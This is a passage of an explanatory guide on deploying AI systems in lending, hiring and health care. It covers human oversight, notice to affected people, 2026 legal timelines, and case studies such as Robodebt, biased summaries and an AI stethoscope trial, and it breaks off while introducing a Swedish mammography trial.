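# Putting AI systems into use: human oversight, notice to the people affected, and fit with business decisions

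## What changes when an AI system goes live, and who is responsible

An AI system goes live when an organisation starts to act on its output, for example when a bank uses its scores to grant or refuse loans, or an employer uses its rankings to draw up a shortlist. This stage, known as deployment, follows development and testing and lasts as long as the system is in use. It involves people who had no part in the testing. Staff have to decide how to act on each score or recommendation, usually with other cases waiting, and the outcome determines whether someone outside the organisation gets a loan or an interview.

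An organisation has three main controls over what happens when an AI system goes live. Human oversight means that particular people check the system and have the power to correct or stop it. Notice means that the organisation tells the people affected that it uses AI, and explains the AI's part when a decision goes against them. Fit with the decision means that the system's output answers the question staff face, in time for them to use it.

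### Why a good test result is not enough

A test before launch typically compares the system's answers on past cases with the known answers and produces an accuracy rate, such as 94%. That rate measures only the system, but what happens to an applicant also depends on the work done around it, which the test doesn't include.

*Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, illustrates the difference with a hiring example. An AI tool ranks several hundred applications for one post, and the hiring manager interviews mainly the people at the top. The manager formally makes every decision, but a strong candidate whom the tool wrongly ranked 200th will probably never come to the manager's attention, and nothing in the manager's normal work will reveal the mistake. The candidate can lose the interview even if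 the tool tested well and the manager is conscientious.

Staff who would spot an error in a quiet week may also miss it when facing a month-end deadline. People who do not know that software contributed to their refusal have less reason to ask for a review, so the organisation may never learn of the mistake. A clerk may misread a single payslip, but a system that misreads a certain kind of payslip will do so for every applicant who has one until somebody notices.

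### A lender in figures

A fictional lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month and uses an AI system, licensed from a software company, that recommends approving or refusing each one. Of these recommendations, 6% are wrong, meaning that a full examination of the file would reverse them. Approving a borrower who loses a job a year later and defaults is not wrong by this definition if nothing in the file pointed that way. Each staff review of a recommendation takes 12 minutes and costs $6, and each wrong decision costs $400. A real lender would estimate separate costs for refusing a sound applicant and approving an unsound one, but this example uses a single figure to keep the arithmetic simple.

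The system makes 600 wrong recommendations a month, and if the lender follows them all, it loses 600 × $400 = $240,000. Reviewing every application would take 2,000 hours of staff time and cost $60,000, so review looks worthwhile.

The review is worth its cost only if the reviewers find most of the 600 errors and leave the other 9,400 recommendations alone. Suppose, using invented rates, that they correct half of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly change 2% of the right ones. They would fix 300 cases and spoil 188, leaving the lender with 112 fewer wrong decisions. That saves $44,800, but the review costs $60,000. The applicants as a group are somewhat better off, while the lender is $15,200 a month worse off than with no review. The value of human oversight depends heavily on how well real reviewers do, which needs to be tested by experiment.

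### Who is who

The software company in this example is the provider, the organisation that builds an AI system or puts it on the market. Some American laws call the provider a "developer". The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A bank that builds its own scoring tool is both provider and deployer.

An output is whatever the system produces: a score, a ranking, a recommendation, a draft, a summary, or an action it takes itself. A decision is what the organisation then does to or for someone, whether a person or a system makes it. If a lender's system recommends refusing an application and the refusal letter goes out without anyone having looked, the recommendation is the output and the refusal is still the lender's decision. The affected person is the one the decision concerns, such as the applicant in this case, or a patient or an employee in others.

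A reviewer is a member of staff who checks individual outputs, before or after they take effect. An overseer is anyone whose task is to monitor the system and intervene, in single cases or in its behaviour as a whole. Every reviewer is therefore an overseer, but some overseers don't check individual outputs. For example, a manager who sees refusals double in a week may switch the system off without having opened any of the files.

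The law gives each of these roles a share of the responsibility. Colorado's new statute, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), requires the provider to give deployers documentation of the system's intended uses, the categories of its training data and its known limitations, with instructions for proper use and human review. The provider must also tell deployers about material changes. Both must keep records for at least three years. If someone sues for unlawful discrimination under existing law, the statute determines how fault is divided between the provider and the deployer.

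The EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, sets out a fuller list of duties for deployers of high-risk systems, meaning those in uses to which the Act applies its strictest duties, such as hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The provider indicates what oversight the system needs, and the deployer decides how to organise its staff to provide it. Financial institutions whose internal controls are already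 governed by EU financial services law meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

Under either law, a deployer still has responsibilities after it buys an AI system. The provider knows how the system behaved in testing, but only the lender can know that its reviewers' time per file has fallen to four minutes.

### The legal timetable

Several start dates changed during 2026, so older guidance is often wrong about them. The table lists the dates as they stood on 5 December 2026.

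| Law | What it covers | Applies from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking synthetic content, if the system was on the market before August) | In application |
| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Original date was 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Later than first planned |
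| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated systems that influence important decisions about people | 1 January 2027 | State adopted rules on 19 November 2026; court order restricts enforcement |
| California privacy regulations | Automated decisions on finance, housing, education, work and health care | 1 January 2027 | Final |
| California SB 947 | Automated discipline and dismissal of employees | 1 July 2027 | Enacted 30 September 2026 |
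| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | 5 February 2026 | In force; statutory code still to come |
| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI in federal agencies | April 2026 | Binds agencies, not private firms |

The European dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. According to its recitals, the dates were postponed because the technical standards and the national bodies meant to assess compliance were late. The transparency duties that already apply include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes. The lender therefore has duties for its customer-service chatbot now, but not for its credit scoring until December 2027.

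Under the regulation, the high-risk rules will apply to a system the lender puts into service in March 2027 only if its design changes significantly from 2 December 2027 onwards. This exemption for systems already in use has no end date, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Launching early to avoid the high-risk rules would be risky for a private deployer, because AI products change often and a significant redesign ends the exemption. Lewis Silkin also advises against waiting, because the duties have not changed and the documentation and governance they require take a long time to build.

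Colorado's Department of Law adopted the rules on 19 November, and they expressly apply the law to loan servicing and debt collection, as National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports. The rules still need a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication, and they become final 20 days after that. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the law in federal court, and the US Justice Department has intervened. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December, to ask for an injunction, though it may choose not to.

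Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that the court's order of 27 April bars the attorney general from bringing cases over, or even investigating, violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, the attorney general could not pursue conduct up to 15 March, even after that date. The statute remains valid and still takes effect on 1 January. It gives individuals no new right to sue, so enforcement rests with the attorney general. Until 2030, that office must also give 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the violation if it considers a fix possible.

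The attorney general also plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, according to Crenshaw (2026) in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that such a statement binds nobody later and does not define "egregious" or "intentional." The objection seems fair. A lender planning for January must obey the statute, but it faces little present risk of a penalty and has no firm date for when that risk will return.

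California's main rules start on the same day, and that date has not changed. On 2 December, Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) still gave it as 1 January 2027. But the two states define the systems they cover very differently, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) shows. California covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside its rules if a reviewer understands the output, weighs it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. Colorado covers output that makes, guides or assists a decision, provided that it has more than a trivial influence on the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) therefore concludes that human review gives no general exemption there. A system with human review that meets California's conditions can thus still be covered in Colorado.

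California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado's apply to businesses of any size. California's privacy statute also exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what loan applicants give lenders.

Employers have more compliance dates to track. The list in National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* (2026) includes California's anti-discrimination regulations on automated employment decisions, in force since 1 October 2025, and a Connecticut act that followed a year later.

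Britain used to ban most significant, wholly automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, but now allows them with safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The change does not apply retroactively. The data protection regulator must now write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is not expected to take effect before 2027.

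In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI. Agencies that didn't apply them had to stop using the AI unless they obtained a waiver.

### Voluntary frameworks

Organisations can also adopt two voluntary frameworks. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, has four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Before launch, an organisation following it records the system's purpose, setting and users, defines how people will oversee the system, tests it in conditions close to real use, and then explicitly decides whether to go ahead. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, concerns the organisation more than the single system. It calls for an AI policy, assigned responsibilities,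 assessments of risk and of the effects on people, internal audits and regular management reviews, and an outside auditor can certify the result. Neither framework is legally binding by itself. Colorado's new statute, as National Law Review (2026) describes it, centres on transparency, notice and recourse for consumers, while the 2024 law it replaced centred on comprehensive risk assessment and the governance of algorithmic discrimination. A certificate may help the lender organise its work or satisfy a business partner, but the lender must still give the notices that Colorado requires.

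## Matching the system's output to the decision staff make

The lender's system estimates how likely an applicant is to default on the loan requested, and recommends refusal if the estimate is above 10%. The loan officers decide whether to lend, but also how much and on what terms. The lender needs to know how much of that decision the recommendations cover before it works out who should check them.

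### Describing the decision

A one-page description of the decision, written before anyone configures the software, is usually enough to find out. The staff who make the decision now should fill in most of it, because they know which documents they really open. The provider's documentation can help them complete the entries about the output. The lender's description might look like this.

| Entry | The lender's answer |
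|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate |
| Who takes it | A loan officer up to $15,000, a senior officer above that |
| Deadline | Two working days after the application is complete |
| Actions open | Approve as requested; offer a smaller or longer loan; ask for another document; refuse |
| Evidence needed | Income, regular outgoings, existing debts, repayment history |
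| What the output means | Estimated chance of default within 24 months on the loan as requested, with "refuse" above 10% |
| What the output leaves out | Whether a different loan would be safe; anything that happened after the last update of the credit file |
| What only staff know | What the applicant explained by phone; that a large local employer is about to close |

The description shows how the system's output differs from the decision officers make, but it does not settle how many applications they look at, which is a question of staffing. Suppose an applicant asks for $12,000 over two years, or $500 a month before interest. The system estimates a 13% chance of default and recommends refusal. The officer can see from the bank statements that the applicant has about $400 a month to spare. The same loan over three years would cost $333 a month, and so would $8,000 over two years. Either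 might be safe, but the system assessed only the loan at $500 a month, so its recommendation doesn't apply to the other two. An officer who takes "refuse" to mean "do not lend to this person" turns away a customer the lender could have served.

The lender could have the system score several versions of each loan. It would be easier to change the wording on the screen to "13% risk of default on $12,000 over 24 months" and let the officer judge the other versions.

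The entry on what the output means has to be exact. Many products show only a number, such as "risk score: 72", so the lender should ask the provider which event the number predicts, over what period, and from whose records. If nobody at the lender can complete the entry, the officers cannot sensibly weigh the score against anything else in the file. This is also a legal problem in California, where the exemption for systems with human review applies only if the reviewer understands the output.

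### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems use commercial software to help choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that give them extra attention. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients with risk scores in the 97th percentile or above were put forward automatically, while doctors had input on whether to put forward their patients with scores from the 55th to the 96th percentile.

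The programmes existed for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted which patients would cost the most. It predicted cost well, and Black and White patients with the same score later cost about the same. But Black patients were less likely to receive treatment, so a Black patient with $5,000 of health costs was on average sicker than a White patient with the same costs. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the software put forward automatically, and the researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias.

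The software predicted costs well, so it would have passed the usual accuracy test. Cost was an understandable choice, because hospitals have good records of it and sicker patients tend to cost more. The prediction might even have suited a programme meant purely to reduce spending, but it was a mistake to use it to decide who needed care.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the health of patients with the same score. The manufacturer repeated the check on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions. According to Chicago Booth, this cut the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure.

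Default is also a stand-in for affordability. A borrower who keeps up the instalments by falling behind on rent counts as a success in the lender's data, although most loan officers would call the loan unaffordable. The lender can use the researchers' method to take a few hundred past customers with similar scores and compare them on a closer measure of affordability, such as rent arrears or further borrowing to meet the instalments. If customers with irregular pay had far more hardship than salaried customers at the same score, officers should not read a low score as evidence that a loan is affordable.

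### Averages treated as proof

A correct figure can also fail to prove what an organisation thinks it proves. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, recovered supposed overpayments of social security. It used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, but the same mistake is easy to make with a score or an automated flag. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the account of the procedure given by a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023).

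The Department of Human Services compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that benefit recipients had declared. For the first three financial years, the comparison produced 866,857 possible overpayments. The department told these recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or their explanation did not resolve it, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. Where that average was above the amount a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the department raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

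Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, $26,000 in all, then loses the work and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. If the employer's return gives the whole year as the period of employment, averaging produces an income of $1,000 in every fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of $425 a fortnight, or $5,525 in total, when the true overpayment is zero.

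Such cases were common. ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* reports that Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher who analysed government data for the Commission, found that almost no recipient with earnings had a completely stable income.

Before Robodebt, the department used the same kind of comparison as a reason to open a file. Compliance officers then spoke to the recipient and asked employers for information. They used averages only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. A discrepancy is a good reason to ask questions, but the new scheme dropped the officers' inquiries and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with evidence of their earnings from five years earlier. A whistle-blower also reported that staff could not check the system's results against evidence that people had already supplied.

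In 2018, officials told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that averaging was the best available evidence and was used only where people had not taken the opportunity to give information. But a missing reply does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The person may not have replied because they had moved house or thrown away old payslips.

The department had a warning before the full launch. According to the Commission, the pilot implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Senior staff measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, neither of which would fall if the debts were wrong. The proposal to ministers did not mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

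The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, including that agencies document the assumptions and data behind such measures and consult front-line staff while designing new programmes.

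A lender can make Robodebt's mistake with a tool that reads bank statements. The tool might report an average income of $3,000 a month for a seasonal worker who earns $6,000 a month for half the year and nothing for the rest. The average is right, but the worker may be unable to pay a $500 instalment in a month without income. The lender can guard against this by stating in its description of the tool which actions each output can justify without further evidence. For instance, if declared income doesn't match bank records, an officer could ask for a payslip but could not refuse the loan on that basis alone.

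### Summaries that soften the facts

Many AI systems now produce text for staff to read, and a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Rickman (2025) tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using records from a London council in which social workers had described older people's needs.

Rickman took 617 of these descriptions and used a language model to write a gender-swapped version of each. For example, an 87-year-old Mrs Smith who could not move around her flat unaided became a Mr Smith of the same age with the same difficulty. Software checks confirmed that the two versions matched sentence by sentence, apart from gendered words. Four models then summarised every version at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Both people in a pair had identical needs, so a consistent difference between the summaries for men and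 women had to come from the model.

Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences by gender, but Google's Gemma played down women's needs. Gemma's summaries used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman was "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. In another pair, the man went into hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's summary had only "health complications".

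These contrasts are obvious when the two summaries are side by side, but a care manager sees only one. Reading a handful of summaries would probably not reveal the pattern either, because terms for physical health were only about 5% more frequent for men across all of Gemma's summaries.

Checking summaries for invented facts would not have helped much. Rickman searched the output of all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, out of about 1.6 million opportunities, in which a model had added a condition that was not in the original. Gemma's differences came mainly from omission. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. The comments were positive on the whole, but the inaccuracies the physicians found were more often missing or confusing information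 than inventions. Inventions can still be serious. One summary changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe".

Rickman's result is narrow. Both newer models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and the records were under about 500 words long. Other researchers, working with Wikipedia text, found more gender bias in Llama 3, so a model that does well on one kind of document may do badly on another. Rickman also did not measure whether care managers would allocate less care after reading the women's summaries. There is some reason to expect an effect, because *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a study of financial analysis, cites an experiment in which AI-generated content shifted what people chose to buy, though choosing a product is very different from allocating care.

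If the lender uses a model to summarise applicants' letters and bank statements, it can run the same swap on its own files. It could change the stated sex in 100 applicants' files, or replace a salary with equal earnings from self-employment, and compare the summaries. It should also list the facts that every summary must include, such as missed payments and recent changes in income. Someone should check a sample of summaries against the full files, because an officer who reads only the summary cannot spot an omission.

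### A device that doctors stopped using

An output can be relevant to a decision and still have little effect because it doesn't fit into the working day. In the TRICORDER trial, UK family doctors received a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then check the recording for signs of a weakened heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), or valve disease.

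Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 practices, 96 to receive the stethoscope and training and 109 to continue as usual. They compared new diagnoses of heart failure over 12 months among all registered patients, about 1.55 million people. The rate in practices with the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). This difference was not significant, and an increase of more than 2% would be hard to reconcile with the data. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly either.

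Doctors rarely used the AI stethoscope, recording 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 patients, or fewer than two per 100 patients. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Kelshiker said that use declined in some practices because the device added steps to routine care and worked poorly with the electronic patient records. The output also created work, because a blood test or scan showed that two-thirds of the people flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it.

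The researchers' second comparison looks far more favourable. They matched patients whom doctors had examined with the device to similar patients in the other practices. Among the examined patients, the rate of new diagnoses was 2.33 times as high for heart failure, 3.45 times for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times for valve disease. News reports in 2025, based on a conference presentation, had led with this comparison.

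Comparing examined patients with matched patients gives weaker evidence than comparing the randomly allocated practices, because doctors chose whom to examine. Random allocation makes the two sets of practices alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. Within a practice, a doctor is more likely to examine the heart of a patient who is breathless or has swollen ankles, and such patients would receive more heart diagnoses with any stethoscope. Matching on age and medical history removes part of this difference, but it can't account for a suspicion that the doctor never wrote down. The statistician Thomas Lumley, in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), adds that the researchers could obtain linked data for only about half of the examined patients. The matched patients had all seen a doctor in person, but not necessarily for a heart examination.

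A rough calculation suggests that selection explains at least some of the gap. If every examination involved a different patient, 1.8% of patients had one. If these patients had only an average risk of heart failure, multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would raise the practices' total by about 2.4%, too little for the trial to detect. But a comment under Lumley's article, quoting the paper, notes that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease. If their risk was three times the average, they would have accounted for about 5.4% of diagnoses even without the examinations, and multiplying those by 2.33 would raise the total by about 7%. The trial's confidence interval makes a rise of that size unlikely.

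The device may still help when doctors use it regularly. In a separate study of 357 patients that Hinze describes, an AI stethoscope detected 92.3% of cases of significant valve disease, compared with 46.2% for a traditional one. But the study included only 13 such cases, and trained study coordinators operated the device. A health service deciding whether to buy AI stethoscopes for its practices should rely on the randomised result, because it reflects what busy doctors did with the devices.

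The lender can estimate the burden on its staff before launch. If officers have to spend two minutes per application copying details from the loan file into a separate window to get a recommendation, 10,000 applications a month will take about 333 hours. Under pressure, officers will probably start to skip this step. A recommendation can also hardly improve the decision if it appears after an officer has told the applicant the answer by phone.

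### A test with past cases

Even a good description of the decision does not show how staff will respond to the system's output. The lender can test this cheaply by giving loan officers past applications, some with the system's recommendation and some without, and recording whether and how their decisions differ. Shadow running, in which the system processes live cases without affecting them, cannot test this because the officers never act on the output.

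Two different officers decide each file independently. One of them, chosen at random, sees the system's recommendation. Senior staff work out the right answer beforehand from the full file, without looking at the recommendation. The officers should have their normal screens and the normal time per file, since easier conditions would make the results look better than they would be in daily work.

Only 6% of the lender's recommendations are wrong, so a random sample of 160 files would contain about ten wrong recommendations, too few to learn from. The lender therefore picks 100 files with correct recommendations and 60 with wrong ones. Suppose the results are as follows.

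| Files | Right decisions without the recommendation | Right decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with a right recommendation | 90 | 98 |
| 60 with a wrong recommendation | 42 | 30 |

Officers make eight more right decisions per 100 when the recommendation is right and 20 fewer per 100 when it is wrong. In a normal month, the lender's system makes 9,400 right recommendations and 600 wrong ones, so it adds 752 right decisions and loses 120, a net gain of 632. But officers would have decided those 120 applications correctly by themselves, so the lender should read the 60 test files closely to learn what such cases have in common. With only 60 files, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 37 per 100.

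Counting right and wrong answers misses some changes in how officers decide. The lender should also record the amount and terms they offered, which documents they opened, and how long they took. If officers offered a smaller or longer loan in 24 of the 160 files without the recommendation, but in only eight with it, that would suggest that a screen showing just "approve" or "refuse" leads them to overlook the other options in the decision description.

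Asking officers whether the system influenced them is an unreliable way to find out. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of people who read AI summaries alongside user reviews, participants generally rated the reviews as more influential than the summaries. But the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants said they were. Officers who sincerely report that they ignore the system's recommendation may still be following it.

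The lender should decide before the test which results would delay the launch. It might set a limit of ten lost decisions per 100 on the files with wrong recommendations. The figures above would exceed that limit, despite the overall gain. The lender would then have to change the screen or the instructions and repeat the test with files the officers have not seen.

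## Choosing which decisions a person makes or checks

The lender's test with past files shows how officers respond to recommendations, but not which applications should reach an officer. There are six basic ways to divide the work between staff and an AI system, and the lender can use different ones for different loans.

| Arrangement | At the lender | Works best when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
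| The system decides and staff check a sample later | Loans under $1,000 go through at once, and an officer rereads 200 a month | Cases are numerous and mistakes are cheap or easy to undo | Mistakes outside the sample stand |
| The system decides routine cases and refers the rest | Officers receive applications with a default risk close to the 10% limit | Most errors are among the cases the system finds doubtful | Nobody looks at a confident mistake |
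| The system recommends and a person decides | An officer sees "refuse" and settles the application | Staff know relevant things that the system does not | Staff may follow wrong recommendations |
| A person decides first, then sees the output | An officer records a decision before the recommendation appears | Independent judgement is valuable and there is time for it | Every case takes the full time of a human decision |
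| The system acts as a second reader | An officer decides, and a senior officer looks again if the system disagrees | Missing a problem is costly | False alarms create extra work |
| People decide without the system | Officers handle loans to new businesses alone | No available output fits the decision | Staff get no help with their own mistakes |

Having an officer decide before seeing the system's recommendation is meant to protect the officer's own judgement. In the lender's test, wrong recommendations led officers into mistakes they would not have made alone. An officer who has recorded an answer may still change it after seeing the recommendation, but the lender then has a record of the change. With a second reader, a disagreement goes to somebody else, so the first officer cannot settle it by giving way.

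People can check a sample of an AI system's decisions afterwards instead of reviewing each one. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes the case for this approach made by Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Price argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate each AI recommendation. In the long term, Price wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal clinical oversight before approval, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. Where clinicians remain involved, Price wants hospitals to give them clear and limited tasks.

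### What the choice depends on

Checking a decision after it takes effect is useful only if the harm can still be corrected. If the lender wrongly refuses an applicant and finds the mistake a few days later, an officer can phone and offer the loan. Money already paid to someone who cannot afford the instalments is harder to recover, although the damage is limited on a loan under $1,000. The case for involving a person before the decision takes effect is stronger when the potential harm is larger and more permanent.

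Some decisions have to be made too quickly for a person to check them first. A bank has to accept or block a card payment within seconds, so its staff can examine the fraud system's decisions only afterwards. The lender has two working days, so its staff can check decisions before or after they take effect. The number of cases also matters. Reviewing every case costs more as the number grows, but the cost of a useful sample hardly changes, because a random sample of 200 files measures the error rate about as precisely in a month with 100,000 applications as in one with 10,000.

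A person reviewing a single case can catch only the errors that are visible in it. An officer with the payslip on screen can notice that the system has misread it. But Price gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it and failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. A doctor elsewhere could not have seen from a single output what the algorithm was relying on. For errors like these, an organisation needs someone to compare results across groups or sites, and having a reviewer check every case adds little.

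### When a review is worth its cost

For errors that a reviewer can see, a short formula shows whether review helps. It uses five quantities:

- *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the false correction rate, the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.
- *L* is the cost of a wrong decision.
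- *c* is the cost of one review.

Take one case that nobody has checked yet. The output is wrong with probability *e*, and the reviewer then corrects it with probability *d*, so on average the review saves *e·d·L*. The output is right with probability 1 − *e*, and the reviewer spoils it with probability *f*, which costs (1 − *e*)·*f·L* on average. Review therefore pays when

*e·d·L* − (1 − *e*)·*f·L* > *c*

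In the lender's test, officers who saw the recommendations corrected 30 of the 60 wrong ones and wrongly changed two of the 100 right ones, so *d* is 50% and *f* is 2%. The table compares these officers with a more skilled group using the same system, and then with that group using a more accurate system. A wrong decision still costs $400 and a review $6.

| | *e* | *d* | *f* | Gain per case before the cost of review | Gain after it |
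|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present officers | 6% | 50% | 2% | $4.48 | −$1.52 |
| Better reviewers | 6% | 70% | 1% | $13.04 | $7.04 |
| Better reviewers, better system | 1% | 70% | 1% | −$1.16 | −$7.16 |

In the last row, the reviewers are as good as before but have few errors to find. Of 10,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong and 9,900 are right. The reviewers correct 70 of the wrong ones and spoil 99 of the right ones, so applicants get 29 more wrong decisions than they would without review. A software update that improves the system can therefore make a useful review harmful, even if the reviewers' work doesn't change.

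Review reduces errors only if *d*/*f*, the catch rate divided by the false correction rate, is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong. If 6% of outputs are wrong, the catch rate has to be about 16 times the false correction rate. If 1% are wrong, it has to be 99 times as high, but even the better reviewers reach a ratio of only 70. These thresholds don't account for the reviewer's time.

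High stakes are the usual argument for human review. The argument holds for the lender's present officers, whose review would save more than it costs if a wrong decision cost more than about $536. But if reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, as in the last row of the table, a higher cost per mistake makes their review more damaging.

The value of review also depends on whose losses the lender counts. The $400 is the lender's own loss, but an applicant who is wrongly refused may also lose a deposit on a car or take out a more expensive loan. If the lender added $150 for such harm, review by the present officers would be worth $6.16 a case, slightly more than the $6 it costs.

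The formula also works for any group of cases within the caseload. The present officers are worth their cost in any group where more than about 6.7% of recommendations are wrong. For the better reviewers, the threshold is about 3.5%. This is the main argument for letting the system decide routine cases and refer the rest. The argument assumes that reviewers do as well on the referred cases as on the test cases, which may not be true if the referred cases are harder for people too.

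### Experiments on people and AI together

In the invented figures for the lender, over a month of 10,000 applications, the system alone would get 9,400 right, officers alone 8,880, and officers who see the system's recommendation 9,512. These figures are rather favourable to the officers, because such combinations have usually done worse in experiments.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large improvement. But it did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the outcomes measured, an organisation would on average have done better to use only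 whichever was stronger.

The effect of combining people and AI depended on which was better alone, and this is more useful than the average for choosing an arrangement. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding a person to an AI system lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. Both tasks used the same screen and pool of participants, and the AI model was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% when they saw the AI's answer, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was more accurate than either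 alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are therefore mainly evidence against that arrangement and provide little evidence about others. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance, and their small average gain was far from statistically significant. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference across the experiments, which should worry a provider that offers explanations as its main safeguard.

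The results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers, not experienced professionals. The AI systems are also old, and AI has since improved more than people have, so it is probably the stronger partner in more cases now. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which also found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

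### How a Swedish trial divided the reading

Breast cancer screening offers much stronger evidence for one division of work. In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in the MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to HealthDay (2026), the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

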